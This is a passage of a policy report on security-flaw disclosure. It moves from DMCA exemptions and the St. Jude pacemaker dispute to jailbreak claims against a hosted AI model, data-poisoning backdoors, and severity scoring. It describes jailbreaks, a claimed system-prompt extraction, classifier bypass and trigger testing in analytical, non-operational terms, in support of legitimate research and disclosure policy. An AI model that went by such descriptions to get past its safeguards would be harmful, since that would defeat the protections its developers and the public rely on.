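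Opponents pointed out that the FDA was already responsible for device safety, so the Copyright Office asked the agency for its views. The FDA's reply, *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015), was mostly about altered devices. It said that patients and doctors might not be able to tell a modified device from an original, and that the FDA might not know who was responsible after an injury. The agency accepted that working together on flaws could fix them more thoroughly, but worried that regulators would struggle to tell good-faith researchers from malicious ones. It asked the Copyright Office to distinguish bench tests on devices that would never treat patients from tests on devices in clinical use, which it said should require ethical oversight.

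In October 2015 the Librarian granted an exemption for security research that covered implanted medical devices and their personal monitors, and a separate one for patients seeking their own data. The conditions on security research followed the FDA's distinction closely. Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled setting designed to avoid harm, and never use the device for patient care afterwards. They also had to obey all other laws, including the CFAA, and wait a year before starting. Public Knowledge (2015), a consumer advocacy group, welcomed the exemptions but said the limits left their use uncertain. According to Boing Boing, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the FDA during that year that manufacturers had used the DMCA to threaten security researchers with lawsuits.

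The 2015 exemption also covered consumer products and vehicles, but a hospital infusion pump like those Rios bought fit none of its categories. The Librarian removed the list of device types in 2018. In 2021 the Librarian also dropped the requirement to obey all other laws, under which a researcher who broke another law could have lost the exemption as well. The exemption still gives no defense against the CFAA, and it doesn't stop a manufacturer from suing over what a researcher publishes, as St. Jude Medical did in 2016.

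The current exemption lasts until October 28, 2027, and the Copyright Office intends to recommend renewing it, according to *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026). Philips and the trade association AdvaMed oppose a separate exemption for repairing medical devices, which the Office will not renew automatically. The FDA's position has changed considerably since its 2015 letter. It now supports giving outsiders access to device software for repair and cybersecurity, but not for changes that could affect safety, according to Citeline's *FDA Supports DMCA Exemption, Including For Cybersecurity*.

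### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption for AI research

The petition for an AI exemption began as a request to study bias in generative models. Supporters, including HackerOne and a group of academics, broadened it to research on "trustworthiness", including discrimination, harmful answers and copyright infringement. They feared that the existing exemption would not cover, for example, testing whether a model could be prompted to produce racist output, since this might not count as a security flaw. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Software and entertainment groups objected that the request was too broad, and that the obstacle for researchers was the AI companies' terms of use.

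In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) accepts that the research is valuable and probably infringes no copyright, but concludes that an exemption would not solve the researchers' problem. A company that dislikes someone's testing can close their account even if copyright law permits the testing.

The researchers' own examples supported this conclusion. One team studying jailbreaks had to limit its tests on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. An author investigating whether the image generator Midjourney copied protected works had his accounts closed, but then opened two more and finished the project. There was no evidence in either case that section 1201 had stopped anyone.

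The Office also doubted that the researchers were breaking digital locks. Opening a new account after a ban may violate a company's terms, but most district courts have held that logging in with valid credentials is not circumvention. A researcher who slows down their requests to stay within a limit is obeying it. Under section 1201, the main feature of a lock is that it opens only for someone with the right key, such as a password. A model's safeguards don't require a key. They let almost any harmless prompt through, and the system processes a jailbreak like any other prompt.

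This is a sensible account of how hosted models work, but the Office gave too much weight to the lack of a concrete example of research that section 1201 had prevented. Researchers seldom publish anything about projects they were too worried to start. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Office must consult, accepted researchers' statements that the law deterred them. NTIA also thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would count as circumvention. The two agencies therefore disagreed about a common kind of test, and a court could side with either.

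The refusal still helped researchers. The Hacking Policy Council, which supported the petition, had asked the Office to confirm that researchers' techniques do not violate section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* treats the Office's reasoning as that confirmation. The Office also warned that an exemption might wrongly suggest that other AI testing was illegal. But its opinion covered only the methods described to it, not breaking into someone else's account.

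As a fallback, NTIA had suggested reading the existing security exemption to cover some AI research. The Office declined, noting that the exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the system's owner. Someone who tests a hosted model against the company's wishes has neither.

The U.S. Copyright Office said that Congress might wish to act, and invited researchers to return with better evidence at the next review. That review is now under way, and the Office has set deadlines for comments on ten groups of proposals, from December 7, 2026 to March 22, 2027. Any new exemptions would begin in October 2027, and until then AI researchers have no exemption of their own.

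### What a safe harbor promises

A company can reduce researchers' legal risk by offering a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against those who act in good faith and follow its rules. HackerOne's standard wording treats good-faith security research as authorized, because liability under the CFAA depends on authorization. It also waives any terms of service that conflict with such research. However, the promise binds only the company that makes it, so prosecutors can still bring charges, and another company can sue if the researcher accesses its servers.

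The safe harbor in Anthropic's former disclosure program left gaps in researchers' protection. Anthropic could decide "in our sole determination" who had acted in good faith, and it could change the policy at any time, though reports made before a change would stay under the earlier terms. The safe harbor did not mention account bans. Because the policy excluded adversarial testing of models, a researcher who emailed Anthropic about a jailbreak could not be sure that the safe harbor covered the testing that found it.

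HackerOne's records list a safe harbor for AI research separately from the standard one. In May 2026, Anthropic's program was listed as having the standard safe harbor, but its entry for the AI safe harbor was blank.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account suspensions. To prevent abuse of the technical safe harbor, a company could let a trusted outside body, such as a university, vet researchers, or it could give suspended researchers a fair appeal. The Copyright Office later quoted the paper's warning that legal protection alone would not prevent suspensions, and used it as a reason to refuse the exemption.

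In March 2025 a larger group of 34 authors, again including Longpre, repeated the call in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), they proposed both kinds of safe harbor, a standard form for reporting flaws, and a center to coordinate disclosure. Cohen and Sherrets, writing for HackerOne, highlight the paper's point that terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. If read broadly, these terms could rule out much ordinary testing. Bugcrowd, another bounty company with an author on the paper, adds that researchers who feel unprotected may keep quiet or publish informally without telling the developer. Both companies sell disclosure services and would gain business if AI developers took this advice, but their explanation is plausible because a researcher whose report reveals a breach of the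 terms has a good reason not to send it.

### Testing on a bench and testing through an account

Radcliffe owned his insulin pump, and Rios bought the Hospira pumps he studied. A manufacturer could threaten to sue them, but it could not disable their pumps. Legal risk was therefore the main obstacle that the government could remove, and the 2015 exemption removed much of it. The exemption was also easier to grant because testing a pump on a bench put no patient in danger.

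A hosted model gives its developer much more control. Nobody outside can buy a copy, every test runs on the developer's computers, and the developer can end the research by closing an account. It may do so by accident, because its monitoring is meant to catch people who repeatedly ask for dangerous material, as researchers testing safeguards do. The developer also has interests that a pump manufacturer doesn't. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that unauthorized testing could be abused and impose computing costs on the company, perhaps making it harder to offer free or cheap services.

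Open-weight models are the exception. Researchers can download one and test it on their own machines, much as Rios tested his pumps, with no account for a developer to suspend. The academics who supported the petition cited this as one reason independent research had concentrated on Meta's open models. A jailbreak found on an open model sometimes works on a hosted one, but confirming this requires an account, as does testing any safety classifier that the developer runs around its own model.

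Studying data poisoning depends less on the developer's permission, at least at first. Anyone can examine suspicious pages on the public web and train a small model on them to see whether a backdoor forms. But testing whether a particular hosted model has learned the backdoor still requires sending it prompts through an account.

For hosted models, a promise not to sue is not enough. Developers would also need to promise not to close accounts for approved testing, and they would need a way to recognize such testing. The FDA's worry about telling researchers from attackers is even more relevant here, because an attacker could claim to be a researcher to keep a useful account. The agency separated bench testing from clinical use. An AI developer could similarly give vetted researchers marked accounts, or a copy of the model and its safeguards that is separate from the public service. Anthropic's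 disclosure program already told people to use a HackerOne email address for test accounts, though only for conventional security work. However, vetting would exclude some capable people, and researchers who depend on the developer for access may hesitate to criticize it. Letting them appeal to someone outside the company would reduce that pressure.

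## Disputes over whether a flaw is real

After a vendor receives a report, its engineers can usually settle whether the flaw is real by trying to reproduce it. The dispute over St. Jude Medical's heart implants lasted much longer, partly because the finders took their results to an investor and stood to profit if other investors believed them.

### MedSec's deal with Muddy Waters

MedSec, a small security research company, examined pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from the major manufacturers. It bought St. Jude's Merlin@home home monitors second-hand and got the programming devices through a doctor. MedSec concluded that St. Jude's security was far worse than its competitors', and that an attacker could use the monitor to interfere with an implant up to about 50 feet away.

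MedSec took this to Muddy Waters, an investment firm run by Carson Block that specializes in short selling, instead of reporting it to St. Jude. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price, return them and keep the difference. Block agreed to pay MedSec a licensing fee and a percentage of any profits, according to Lincoln Daily News (2016). Both firms would gain if the findings pushed down St. Jude's share price. St. Jude had agreed that April to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *St. Jude Files Suit in Minnesota over Heart Device Allegations* (2016).

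Muddy Waters' report of August 25, 2016, reposted as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Muddy Waters Is Short St. Jude Medical, Inc. (STJ)*, describes two attacks that MedSec had demonstrated. One appeared to "crash" an implant, perhaps making it pace the heart dangerously, and the other drained its battery. Muddy Waters claimed that unskilled hackers could exploit the main weaknesses and that an attack could in theory reach a very large number of patients. It saw a strong possibility that St. Jude would lose nearly half its revenue for about two years while it recalled and repaired the devices. This estimate included a type of implant that MedSec had not tested but which worked with the same monitor.

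The report disclosed the short position and MedSec's share of the profits. It left out technical details that could help an attacker, and Muddy Waters said it was giving a version to the FDA and the Department of Homeland Security. St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10 percent that day (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*).

### St. Jude's denial and the Michigan review

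St. Jude's chief technology officer called the allegations "absolutely untrue" but gave no examples of errors. The next day the company said that most of the observations applied to older versions of its products (Finkle, 2016, *St. Jude says report by short sellers 'false and misleading'*). Muddy Waters replied with a video of the supposed crash. St. Jude answered that the video showed a security feature that locks out radio communication, and that the pacemaker's medical functions still worked, MPO reported. Muddy Waters also published an analysis by a former CIA polygrapher, who found signs of deception in St. Jude's statement, but this did not help establish whether the implants were safe.

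On August 30, researchers at the University of Michigan, who had no financial ties to any of the three companies, published a test of one piece of the evidence. Muddy Waters had printed a photograph of a programmer's screen covered in warnings as a sign that the attack had worked. The Michigan team got the same warnings from a new defibrillator of the same model, because its wires were not connected to heart tissue. Measurements reported in *Correlation is Not Causation* showed that the device kept sending out 40 pulses a minute, as it had been set to do.

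According to the University of Michigan's *Holes found in report on St. Jude medical device security* (2016), Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, said the team was calling the report inconclusive, not false. The test showed that the photograph did not prove a crash. The test did not address the battery attack or whether someone could use an altered monitor to send commands to an implant.

### The lawsuit and the second test

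On September 7, St. Jude sued Muddy Waters, MedSec and three people connected with them in federal court in Minnesota. It accused them of defamation and of a scheme to manipulate its share price, and sought damages and the surrender of their profits, according to MPR News' *St. Jude sues short-seller over heart device allegations* (2016). St. Jude cited the Michigan review as evidence in its complaint, MD+DI's *St. Jude Sues Over Cybersecurity Accusations* reported.

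In October the defendants argued that the First Amendment protected their statements. They also filed a 53-page report by Bishop Fox, a security consultancy that Muddy Waters' lawyers had hired. Its main author, Carl Livitt, judged the security claims "by and large, accurate", according to Fierce Healthcare.

Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins University cryptographer and one of the outside experts on the Bishop Fox team, describes the team's work in *A few notes on Medsec and St. Jude Medical*, on his blog Cryptography Engineering. The team watched MedSec send commands to a defibrillator from an altered home monitor, and confirmed with a meter that the defibrillator delivered shocks. They then repeated the attack themselves with a second monitor, after checking that the tape over its screws was intact, suggesting that nobody had opened it. This took less than three hours, though they used MedSec's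 software. They also studied the programmer's software to learn why the implant accepted the commands, and found that the implant accepted a universal code.

Green stresses that a mass attack was hypothetical, because MedSec had not shown how to take over patients' monitors remotely or break into St. Jude's servers. He also discloses that Bishop Fox paid him for his time and travel. Since Muddy Waters was the client, a reader in October 2016 had some reason to be cautious. But the team had measured the shocks directly and repeated the attack on other equipment, and St. Jude could have done the same.

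The Michigan and Bishop Fox results are compatible because they concern different claims. Michigan examined the evidence for a crash, while the tests Green describes involved sending commands.

### What the regulators found

On January 9, 2017, the FDA and ICS-CERT, the federal coordinator, confirmed that the home monitor had vulnerabilities that could put patients at high risk if exploited. St. Jude, which Abbott had bought the week before, released a patch the same day. The agencies knew of no real attacks, and the FDA told patients to keep using their monitors. *FDA, DHS Find Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Heart Devices* (Mezher, 2017) also reports that the patch did not fix everything and that MedSec's chief executive considered some of the remaining flaws serious.

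The FDA then inspected St. Jude's plant in Sylmar, California. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), sent to Abbott on April 12, revealed that St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment, dated April 2, 2014, which identified the universal code as a hazard more than two years before MedSec went public. St. Jude had classed the code as a safety measure because it allowed emergency communication with the implant, and had never assessed the danger it created. The company had also rated several other risks as acceptable, although the assessors had found them inadequately controlled.

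The inspectors also found that St. Jude's engineers had tested whether the monitor's network ports opened for authorized connections, but not whether they blocked unauthorized ones. The company had also released its January patch before completing the investigation of causes that its own procedures required.

Much of the letter was about defibrillator batteries that ran down early because of a physical fault unrelated to hacking. St. Jude had begun a recall over this fault in October 2016, but this was not the recall Muddy Waters had predicted.

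| Claim by MedSec and Muddy Waters | What others found |
|---|---|
| An altered home monitor can make an implant deliver shocks | Green's team reproduced it and the FDA confirmed the risk |
| An attacker can drain an implant's battery | The FDA confirmed the risk |
| An attack can crash an implant | Unproven: the Michigan team got the same warnings from a working device |
| Unskilled hackers could exploit the weaknesses | ICS-CERT judged that an attack needed high skill |
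| An attack could reach a very large number of patients | Nobody demonstrated it |
| St. Jude would probably have to recall its implants and stop selling them | Neither had happened by January 2017, though a pacemaker recall followed that August, carried out through a software update |

The lawsuit continued despite these findings. Abbott and Muddy Waters "quietly settled" it in February 2018, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Issues New Cybersecurity Patch For Cardiac Devices*, so the court never decided whether the report was false or defamatory.

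### Whether MedSec was right to bypass St. Jude

MedSec and Muddy Waters said they doubted that St. Jude would put patients before profits if they approached it privately. They argued that the Department of Homeland Security had investigated the company's devices in 2014 and serious flaws remained, and that patients had a right to know. Chris Wysopal, a security executive, gave a more commercial reason why short sellers appeal to researchers. He told Reuters, in a story carried by Lincoln Daily News, that a company that receives a free report fixes the flaw and the researcher earns nothing.

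The FDA's letter supports their distrust of St. Jude. The company had misjudged a warning from its own consultants, so it might well have misjudged one from strangers. Publicity may also have sped up the fix, which came 137 days after the report. By comparison, Billy Rios had waited almost a year for an advisory about Hospira's infusion pump. But St. Jude never received a private report, so nobody can know how it would have responded to one.

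St. Jude's chief executive accused MedSec and Muddy Waters of frightening patients for profit and avoiding the established channels, according to Asian Hospital & Healthcare Management (2016). The charge about channels is more persuasive. If MedSec didn't trust St. Jude, it could have gone to the FDA or ICS-CERT, as Rios had done, and published later if the agencies did nothing. MedSec approached Muddy Waters about three months before the report came out, and the agencies could have used that time to test the devices.

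The publicity also carried a medical risk. Hemal Nayak, a heart specialist who advised MedSec, was recommending that his patients unplug their home monitors. Thomas Crawford, the cardiologist on the Michigan team, objected that home monitoring reduces harm to patients and may reduce deaths. St. Jude later delivered its patch through the monitor, so patients who had followed Nayak's advice would have had to plug it back in to be protected.

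Tying MedSec's pay to St. Jude's share price also made the report less reliable. A short seller profits from the first few days of alarm, whether or not the claims later prove true. The claims most likely to frighten investors were the crash, the ease of attack and the long halt in sales, and these turned out to be among the weakest. MedSec was right about the central flaw and had good reason not to rely on St. Jude alone, but that did not justify going to an investor before a regulator.

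Abbott's idea of the established channels was rather one-sided. In May 2017 Muddy Waters published part of a settlement proposal that would have barred the firm from telling the FDA or Homeland Security about flaws in Abbott's devices unless it was subpoenaed. Even then, it would have had to notify Abbott and wait 14 days. According to Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs* (2017), Abbott said that it only wanted advance notice and did not want to interfere with government inquiries. But coordinated disclosure lets a finder go to a coordinator without the vendor's permission, which is essential when the vendor denies the flaw.

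### The Contec monitor: a backdoor or a bad design

The two sides in St. Jude's case disagreed about what the devices would do, but the dispute over the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made vital-signs monitor, was about why it behaved as it did.

On January 30, 2025, CISA announced that the monitor contained a backdoor. The monitor could send patient data to an internet address built into its software, and could download and run files from it. The address belonged to a university, not to Contec or a hospital. CISA thought it very unlikely that this was just a way to deliver updates, because the software did not verify the files or track versions. The FDA knew of no injuries or attacks, but it told hospitals to disconnect the monitors from their networks and to stop using any that depended on remote monitoring.

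Within days, researchers at the security company Claroty examined the monitor and agreed about the address, but concluded that it was probably an insecure design and not a hidden backdoor. The manuals from Contec and its resellers printed the address and told hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server, which would keep the data inside the hospital. Contec seems to have picked an address that already belonged to someone else, so a monitor on a network without a server at that address could send the data outside the hospital.

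Claroty's explanation fits the evidence better, because the manual lists the address and people who plant a secret backdoor don't usually publish that. A company could still disguise a backdoor as a clumsy feature, so the manual doesn't prove Contec innocent. Whichever explanation was right, the immediate advice to hospitals was to take the monitor off the network. Intent matters more when a hospital decides how urgently to replace its monitors and whether to trust Contec's next update. CISA could have reported the dangerous behavior at once and waited to call it a "backdoor" until it had checked the innocent explanation.

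Data poisoning is likely to cause similar disputes. Testers may agree that a model misbehaves when its input contains a certain phrase but disagree about whether someone planted the behavior or the model learned it from ordinary text.

### Pliny and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Its safety classifiers could hand conversations about hacking, biology and other high-risk subjects to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed the safeguards and obtained useful material on subjects including cybersecurity and explosives.

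The public evidence consisted of Pliny's description of the method, several screenshots, and a text that Pliny said was the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the text was genuine. Even a genuine system prompt would not show that the classifiers had failed.

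SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information that was already public. Anthropic had also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get truly dangerous material. It argued that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models.

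Part of this dispute is about what "jailbreak" means. If it means getting past any safeguard, then persuading a model to drop its refusals counts, and Anthropic comes close to conceding in its reply that Pliny did so. Anthropic counted only classifier failures that led to serious help. Both accounts could be true, but *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (Schneier, 2026) reported only that someone had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

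The factual part was harder to settle. A screenshot cannot prove which model wrote an answer, especially when the product sometimes switches models during a conversation. Anthropic could check its own records, but outsiders had to rely on its account of them. There was also little time to repeat the test, because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 after a government order. The order was apparently based on a separate finding by Amazon, not on Pliny's posts.

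0DIN, a company that tests models against a catalog of known attacks, had begun its own trials before the suspension. It counted 11 working jailbreaks in Fable 5, compared with 91 in Opus 4.8 and 130 in the earlier Opus 4.7. This suggests that the safeguards had improved a great deal but were not perfect. 0DIN offers a scanner for this kind of testing, so it may have an interest in the results. Its count also does not establish whether Pliny's method worked or whether any of the 11 would meet Anthropic's definition. No neutral party had access to both the model and Anthropic's records, as the FDA had in the St. Jude case.

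### What independent confirmation needs

The St. Jude tests are a good example of how to confirm a flaw in a device. Testers need the same model of device, with the same software, and a way to measure what it does. The Michigan team measured the pulses directly instead of trusting the screen. They also ran a control, looking for the same warnings without an attack. Green's team used a second monitor to check that the result did not depend on MedSec's equipment. Nobody needed St. Jude's permission for any of this, and the devices did not change between tests.

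For a hosted AI model, the developer would have to keep the version in question available to the testers. The developer would have to preserve the whole system, including the classifiers and the rules for switching to another model, because an update to any part could make a real jailbreak fail. Cattell and colleagues want reports to include sample inputs and outputs in a form that software can check automatically. They also want the developer to keep the samples and rerun them on later versions, since a repaired flaw can come back.

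Testers also need repeated trials, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a jailbreak works on one attempt in five. A tester who tries it three times has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of seeing it fail every time, and could wrongly reject the report. With ten attempts the chance falls to 11 percent, and with 20 to about 1 percent. The finder's report also needs a success rate from repeated trials, because a screenshot of one success doesn't show how many attempts failed before it.

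Finally, the two sides need to agree on a test of harm. A defibrillator that shocks someone on a stranger's command is clearly dangerous, but a model's answer about explosives could be a recipe or just general information from an encyclopedia. The testers could compare the answer with what a search engine or a weaker model provides, which would serve the same purpose as Michigan's control. For answers about weapons, the judges would need expertise and permission to handle the material. They should settle the standard before seeing the answers, so that neither side can adjust it to fit the result.

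A suspected backdoor from data poisoning needs a different control. Testers can run the same prompts with the trigger, without it, and with other unusual phrases in its place to check whether the model is reacting to that trigger in particular. This would confirm the behavior, but tracing it to planted material would also require the training data or the means to train a comparable model without the suspect pages. For a large commercial model, only the developer is likely to have either.

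### A panel to settle disputes

Cattell and colleagues argue that a vendor should not alone decide whether a flaw exists, particularly when nobody else can verify it. In ordinary disclosure, a researcher whose report the vendor rejects has little choice but to go public. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel as an alternative.

The reporter starts by sending the vendor examples of bad outputs and explaining how they violate the model's published purpose and limits. The vendor first checks whether the examples support the claim, then whether the behavior falls outside what it promised. It can reject the report at either stage, or argue that the examples are unrepresentative. The reporter can appeal any rejection to the panel, which may ask the vendor for supporting data and look at confidential material the reporter cannot see. If the panel sides with the reporter, the flaw gets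 official recognition and the vendor has to start addressing it.

Precedents include the CVE program's route for appeals and the mediation that the bounty companies Bugcrowd and HackerOne provide between researchers and vendors. Cattell and colleagues expect most cases to end without the panel and planned to test the process at the DEF CON conference in August 2024.

A panel could have helped in Pliny's case. Pliny could have given it the full prompts in private, Anthropic could have provided its records, and the panel could have rerun the prompts on a preserved copy of the system. It might then have announced whether the method defeated only the model's refusals or its classifiers as well, without publishing anything dangerous.

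The weak point is that the vendor writes the standard the panel would apply. The vendor describes what its model is for, and can list known problems it doesn't intend to fix as out of scope. A developer could define a jailbreak so narrowly that almost none would count, and the panel would have to agree. Cattell and colleagues partly address this by letting the panel consider uses that have become common even if the vendor never listed them, and recommend publication when the possible harm is serious enough. For dangerous jailbreaks, a standard shared by all developers, like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for their clearinghouse, would be safer than one each company writes for itself.

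The panel would also have to work fast. Only three days passed between the release of Fable 5 and its suspension, while the agencies took more than four months to confirm the flaws in St. Jude's monitor. A provisional finding on whether the method works, followed by a slower judgment of how much harm it could do, would be more useful than a single late ruling. The proposal also doesn't require developers to take part, so the panel would depend on companies agreeing to it before they are in a dispute they could lose.

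### Whether short sellers could profit from AI flaws

When Pliny made the claim in June 2026, nobody could sell Anthropic's shares short because the company was still private. It listed on Nasdaq on November 19 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the $1.5 trillion value reported in AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), a 5 percent fall like the one St. Jude's shares suffered would wipe out about $75 billion. A researcher could now, in principle, make the same kind of deal that MedSec made.

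An ordinary jailbreak would probably be a poor basis for a short seller's bet, though this is inference, not a report of anything a short seller has done. Investors already know that people jailbreak every model, and a developer can often block a particular method within days without losing a customer. Muddy Waters, by contrast, could threaten St. Jude with the recall of products that brought in 46 percent of its revenue. Alphabet was already a listed company, but a jailbreak of its Gemini model would affect only a small part of its business.

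A finding that might lead a government to halt sales would be more valuable to a short seller. The suspension of Fable 5 showed that this can happen, which gives short sellers a reason to describe a jailbreak to officials in the most alarming terms. A credible report of a backdoor could also lower the developer's share price, because customers might stop using the model while the developer investigated, and retraining could take a long time.

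Short sellers could benefit from the difficulty of checking claims about AI flaws. St. Jude's shares fell before anyone had tested MedSec's findings, and doubt about a hosted model could last longer because outsiders may be unable to test the claims at all. But investors might learn to ignore claims that nobody can verify. Researchers would also face legal risks. St. Jude's lawsuit lasted 17 months even though the regulators confirmed the central flaw, and anyone who had joined one of Anthropic's private bounties would already have promised not to publish.

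If such deals appear, developers and regulators could reduce the damage by having a trusted body ready to test a claim within a day or two. Short sellers could still profit from true findings, but exaggerated ones would have less time to move the price.

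## Scoring how serious a flaw is

Once the vendor accepts that a flaw is real, someone has to decide how urgent it is. Device manufacturers have long used CVSS for this, recently with a supplement written for medicine. AI developers got their first detailed draft of a jailbreak severity scale in July 2026.

### How CVSS turns answers into a number

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains CVSS as an open standard. The base metrics in CVSS describe the flaw itself. Temporal metrics cover things that change over time, such as whether attack code is circulating, and environmental metrics cover the setting where a customer uses the product. Advisories normally give the base score. In CVSS 3.0, the version the FDA's medical supplement uses, this score is calculated from eight base metrics.

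| Metric | What the scorer asks | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Does the attack need special conditions? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
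| User interaction (UI) | Does someone else have to do something? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Can the attack spread to a component under separate control? | Changes the formula |
| Confidentiality (C), integrity (I), availability (A) | Can the attacker read, alter or block data or functions? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 (for each of the three) |

If the scope is unchanged, the formula is:

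Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score = Impact + Exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

If the impact is zero, the score is zero, however easy the attack is. If the scope changes, impact becomes 7.52 × (B − 0.029) − 3.25 × (B − 0.02)¹⁵, where B is the expression in square brackets. A change in scope also multiplies the sum by 1.08 and raises the weights for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.50.

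The FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision* lists the answers for several real device flaws without naming the manufacturers. In one case, the attacker had to be on an adjacent network and meet special conditions, but needed no login and no help from a user. The attacker could alter data but not read or block it. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, and the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62. Their sum is 5.22, which rounds up to 5.3. That is a Medium score in CVSS, where Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical is anything above that.

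For CVSS 4.0, by contrast, the designers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, asked experts to compare the groups, and assigned scores from the resulting order, according to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). This makes the scores easier to defend as expert opinion, but people can no longer check them with a pocket calculator.

### Why the number can misstate clinical danger

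CVSS 3.0 gives equal weight to reading, altering and blocking data. This is reasonable for an office network but odd for a drug pump. Suppose one flaw lets anyone on a hospital's network read patients' names from a pump, and another lets them change the dose. If everything else is the same, each flaw has an impact of 3.60 and an exploitability of 3.89, so both score 7.5, even though only the second could kill someone.

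*Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019) explains that CVSS was developed for corporate computer systems and doesn't prompt analysts to think about how a clinic uses a device. For example, a doctor may lose nothing by waiting five seconds for a device's event history, but a one-minute delay in an emergency room may be fatal.

The decimal point also makes CVSS scores look more precise than they are. The FDA notes that the answers are rankings to which the formula assigns numbers. A flaw that scores 8 is therefore not twice as dangerous as one that scores 4.

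### The MITRE rubric

Coley and Chase wrote their rubric at MITRE under contract to the FDA, with help from manufacturers, hospitals and security experts. It keeps the CVSS formula and adds questions that help the analyst choose each value in it. In October 2020 the FDA accepted the rubric as a qualified tool for judging flaws in devices already on the market, and said that anyone who publishes a score should also publish the answers used to produce it. MedSec, the company behind the St. Jude findings, produced a calculator for the rubric.

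To choose the attack vector, the analyst first asks whether the attacker can use any network or communication protocol. If the device uses ordinary internet protocols, the vector is "network", even if the device is behind a hospital firewall. Wireless attacks over other protocols count as "local" within about 10 feet and "adjacent" beyond that. Coley and Chase admit that the 10-foot line is debatable, since an attacker with better equipment can reach further.

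The next questions are about what the attacker needs. Analysts must ignore how hard the flaw was to discover and assume that the attacker has the manuals, the default passwords and a ready-made program for the attack. An attack on an old device that treats every user alike requires no privileges. If a nurse has to approve a change on the pump's screen before it takes effect, the attack requires user interaction.

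The score for the imaginary pump with no password depends heavily on these answers. In this example, the attacker can read, alter and block the pump's dose settings, and the scope is unchanged.

| What the attack needs | Base score |
|---|---|
| Access to the hospital network only | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Access to the hospital network, and a nurse's approval of the change | 8.8 (High) |
| A radio within about 10 feet | 8.4 (High) |
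| Physical contact with the pump | 6.8 (Medium) |

Scope is the hardest question, and people in MITRE's working group had trouble even discussing it. One of the rubric's examples is a home monitor for a pacemaker. If an attacker can only falsify the readings that the monitor sends to the hospital, the scope is unchanged. The scope changes if the monitor also contains code that could reprogram the pacemaker, as it might if the manufacturer reused software from the devices clinics use to program pacemakers.

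To score impact, the analyst considers six kinds of data or function: patients' personal information, diagnosis and monitoring, treatment, clinical workflow, passwords and keys, and anything else that is sensitive. The analyst asks whether the attacker can read, alter or block each one, and how badly. The worst answer for each of these three actions becomes the CVSS answer, and "unknown" generally counts as the worst case. Any answer that suggests a possible risk to patient safety is flagged, because the manufacturer may need a separate hazard analysis.

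The flaw that first scored 5.3 rose to 8.0 when its manufacturer used the rubric. The team now judged that the attack needed no special conditions but did require action by a user, which raised exploitability from 1.62 to 2.07. Most of the increase came from impact, which rose from 3.60 to 5.87 because the team decided that an attacker could also read and block data. A finder's report describes one attack, but the same flaw may allow others. According to the FDA, the team had originally considered only what the researcher claimed and overlooked other effects that only the team was in a position to know about.

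When manufacturers used the rubric to rescore six flaws, three stayed in the same severity band, two dropped and one rose. The two dropped mainly because the teams reconsidered the scope. Participants thought the new scores were more accurate, but MITRE ran the trials itself, and they covered only 14 real or invented flaws at four manufacturers.

The rubric also can't separate the two flaws that tied at 7.5, because it doesn't change the weights, so leaking names and changing doses still count equally in the formula. Only the safety flag on the second flaw distinguishes them, and a reader who sees just the score will miss it. The FDA was therefore right to ask for the answers as well as the score.

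### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

The three CVSS impact questions fit jailbreaks so poorly that a strict scorer could answer "none" to all of them and give a score of zero to a jailbreak that helps someone attack a power station.

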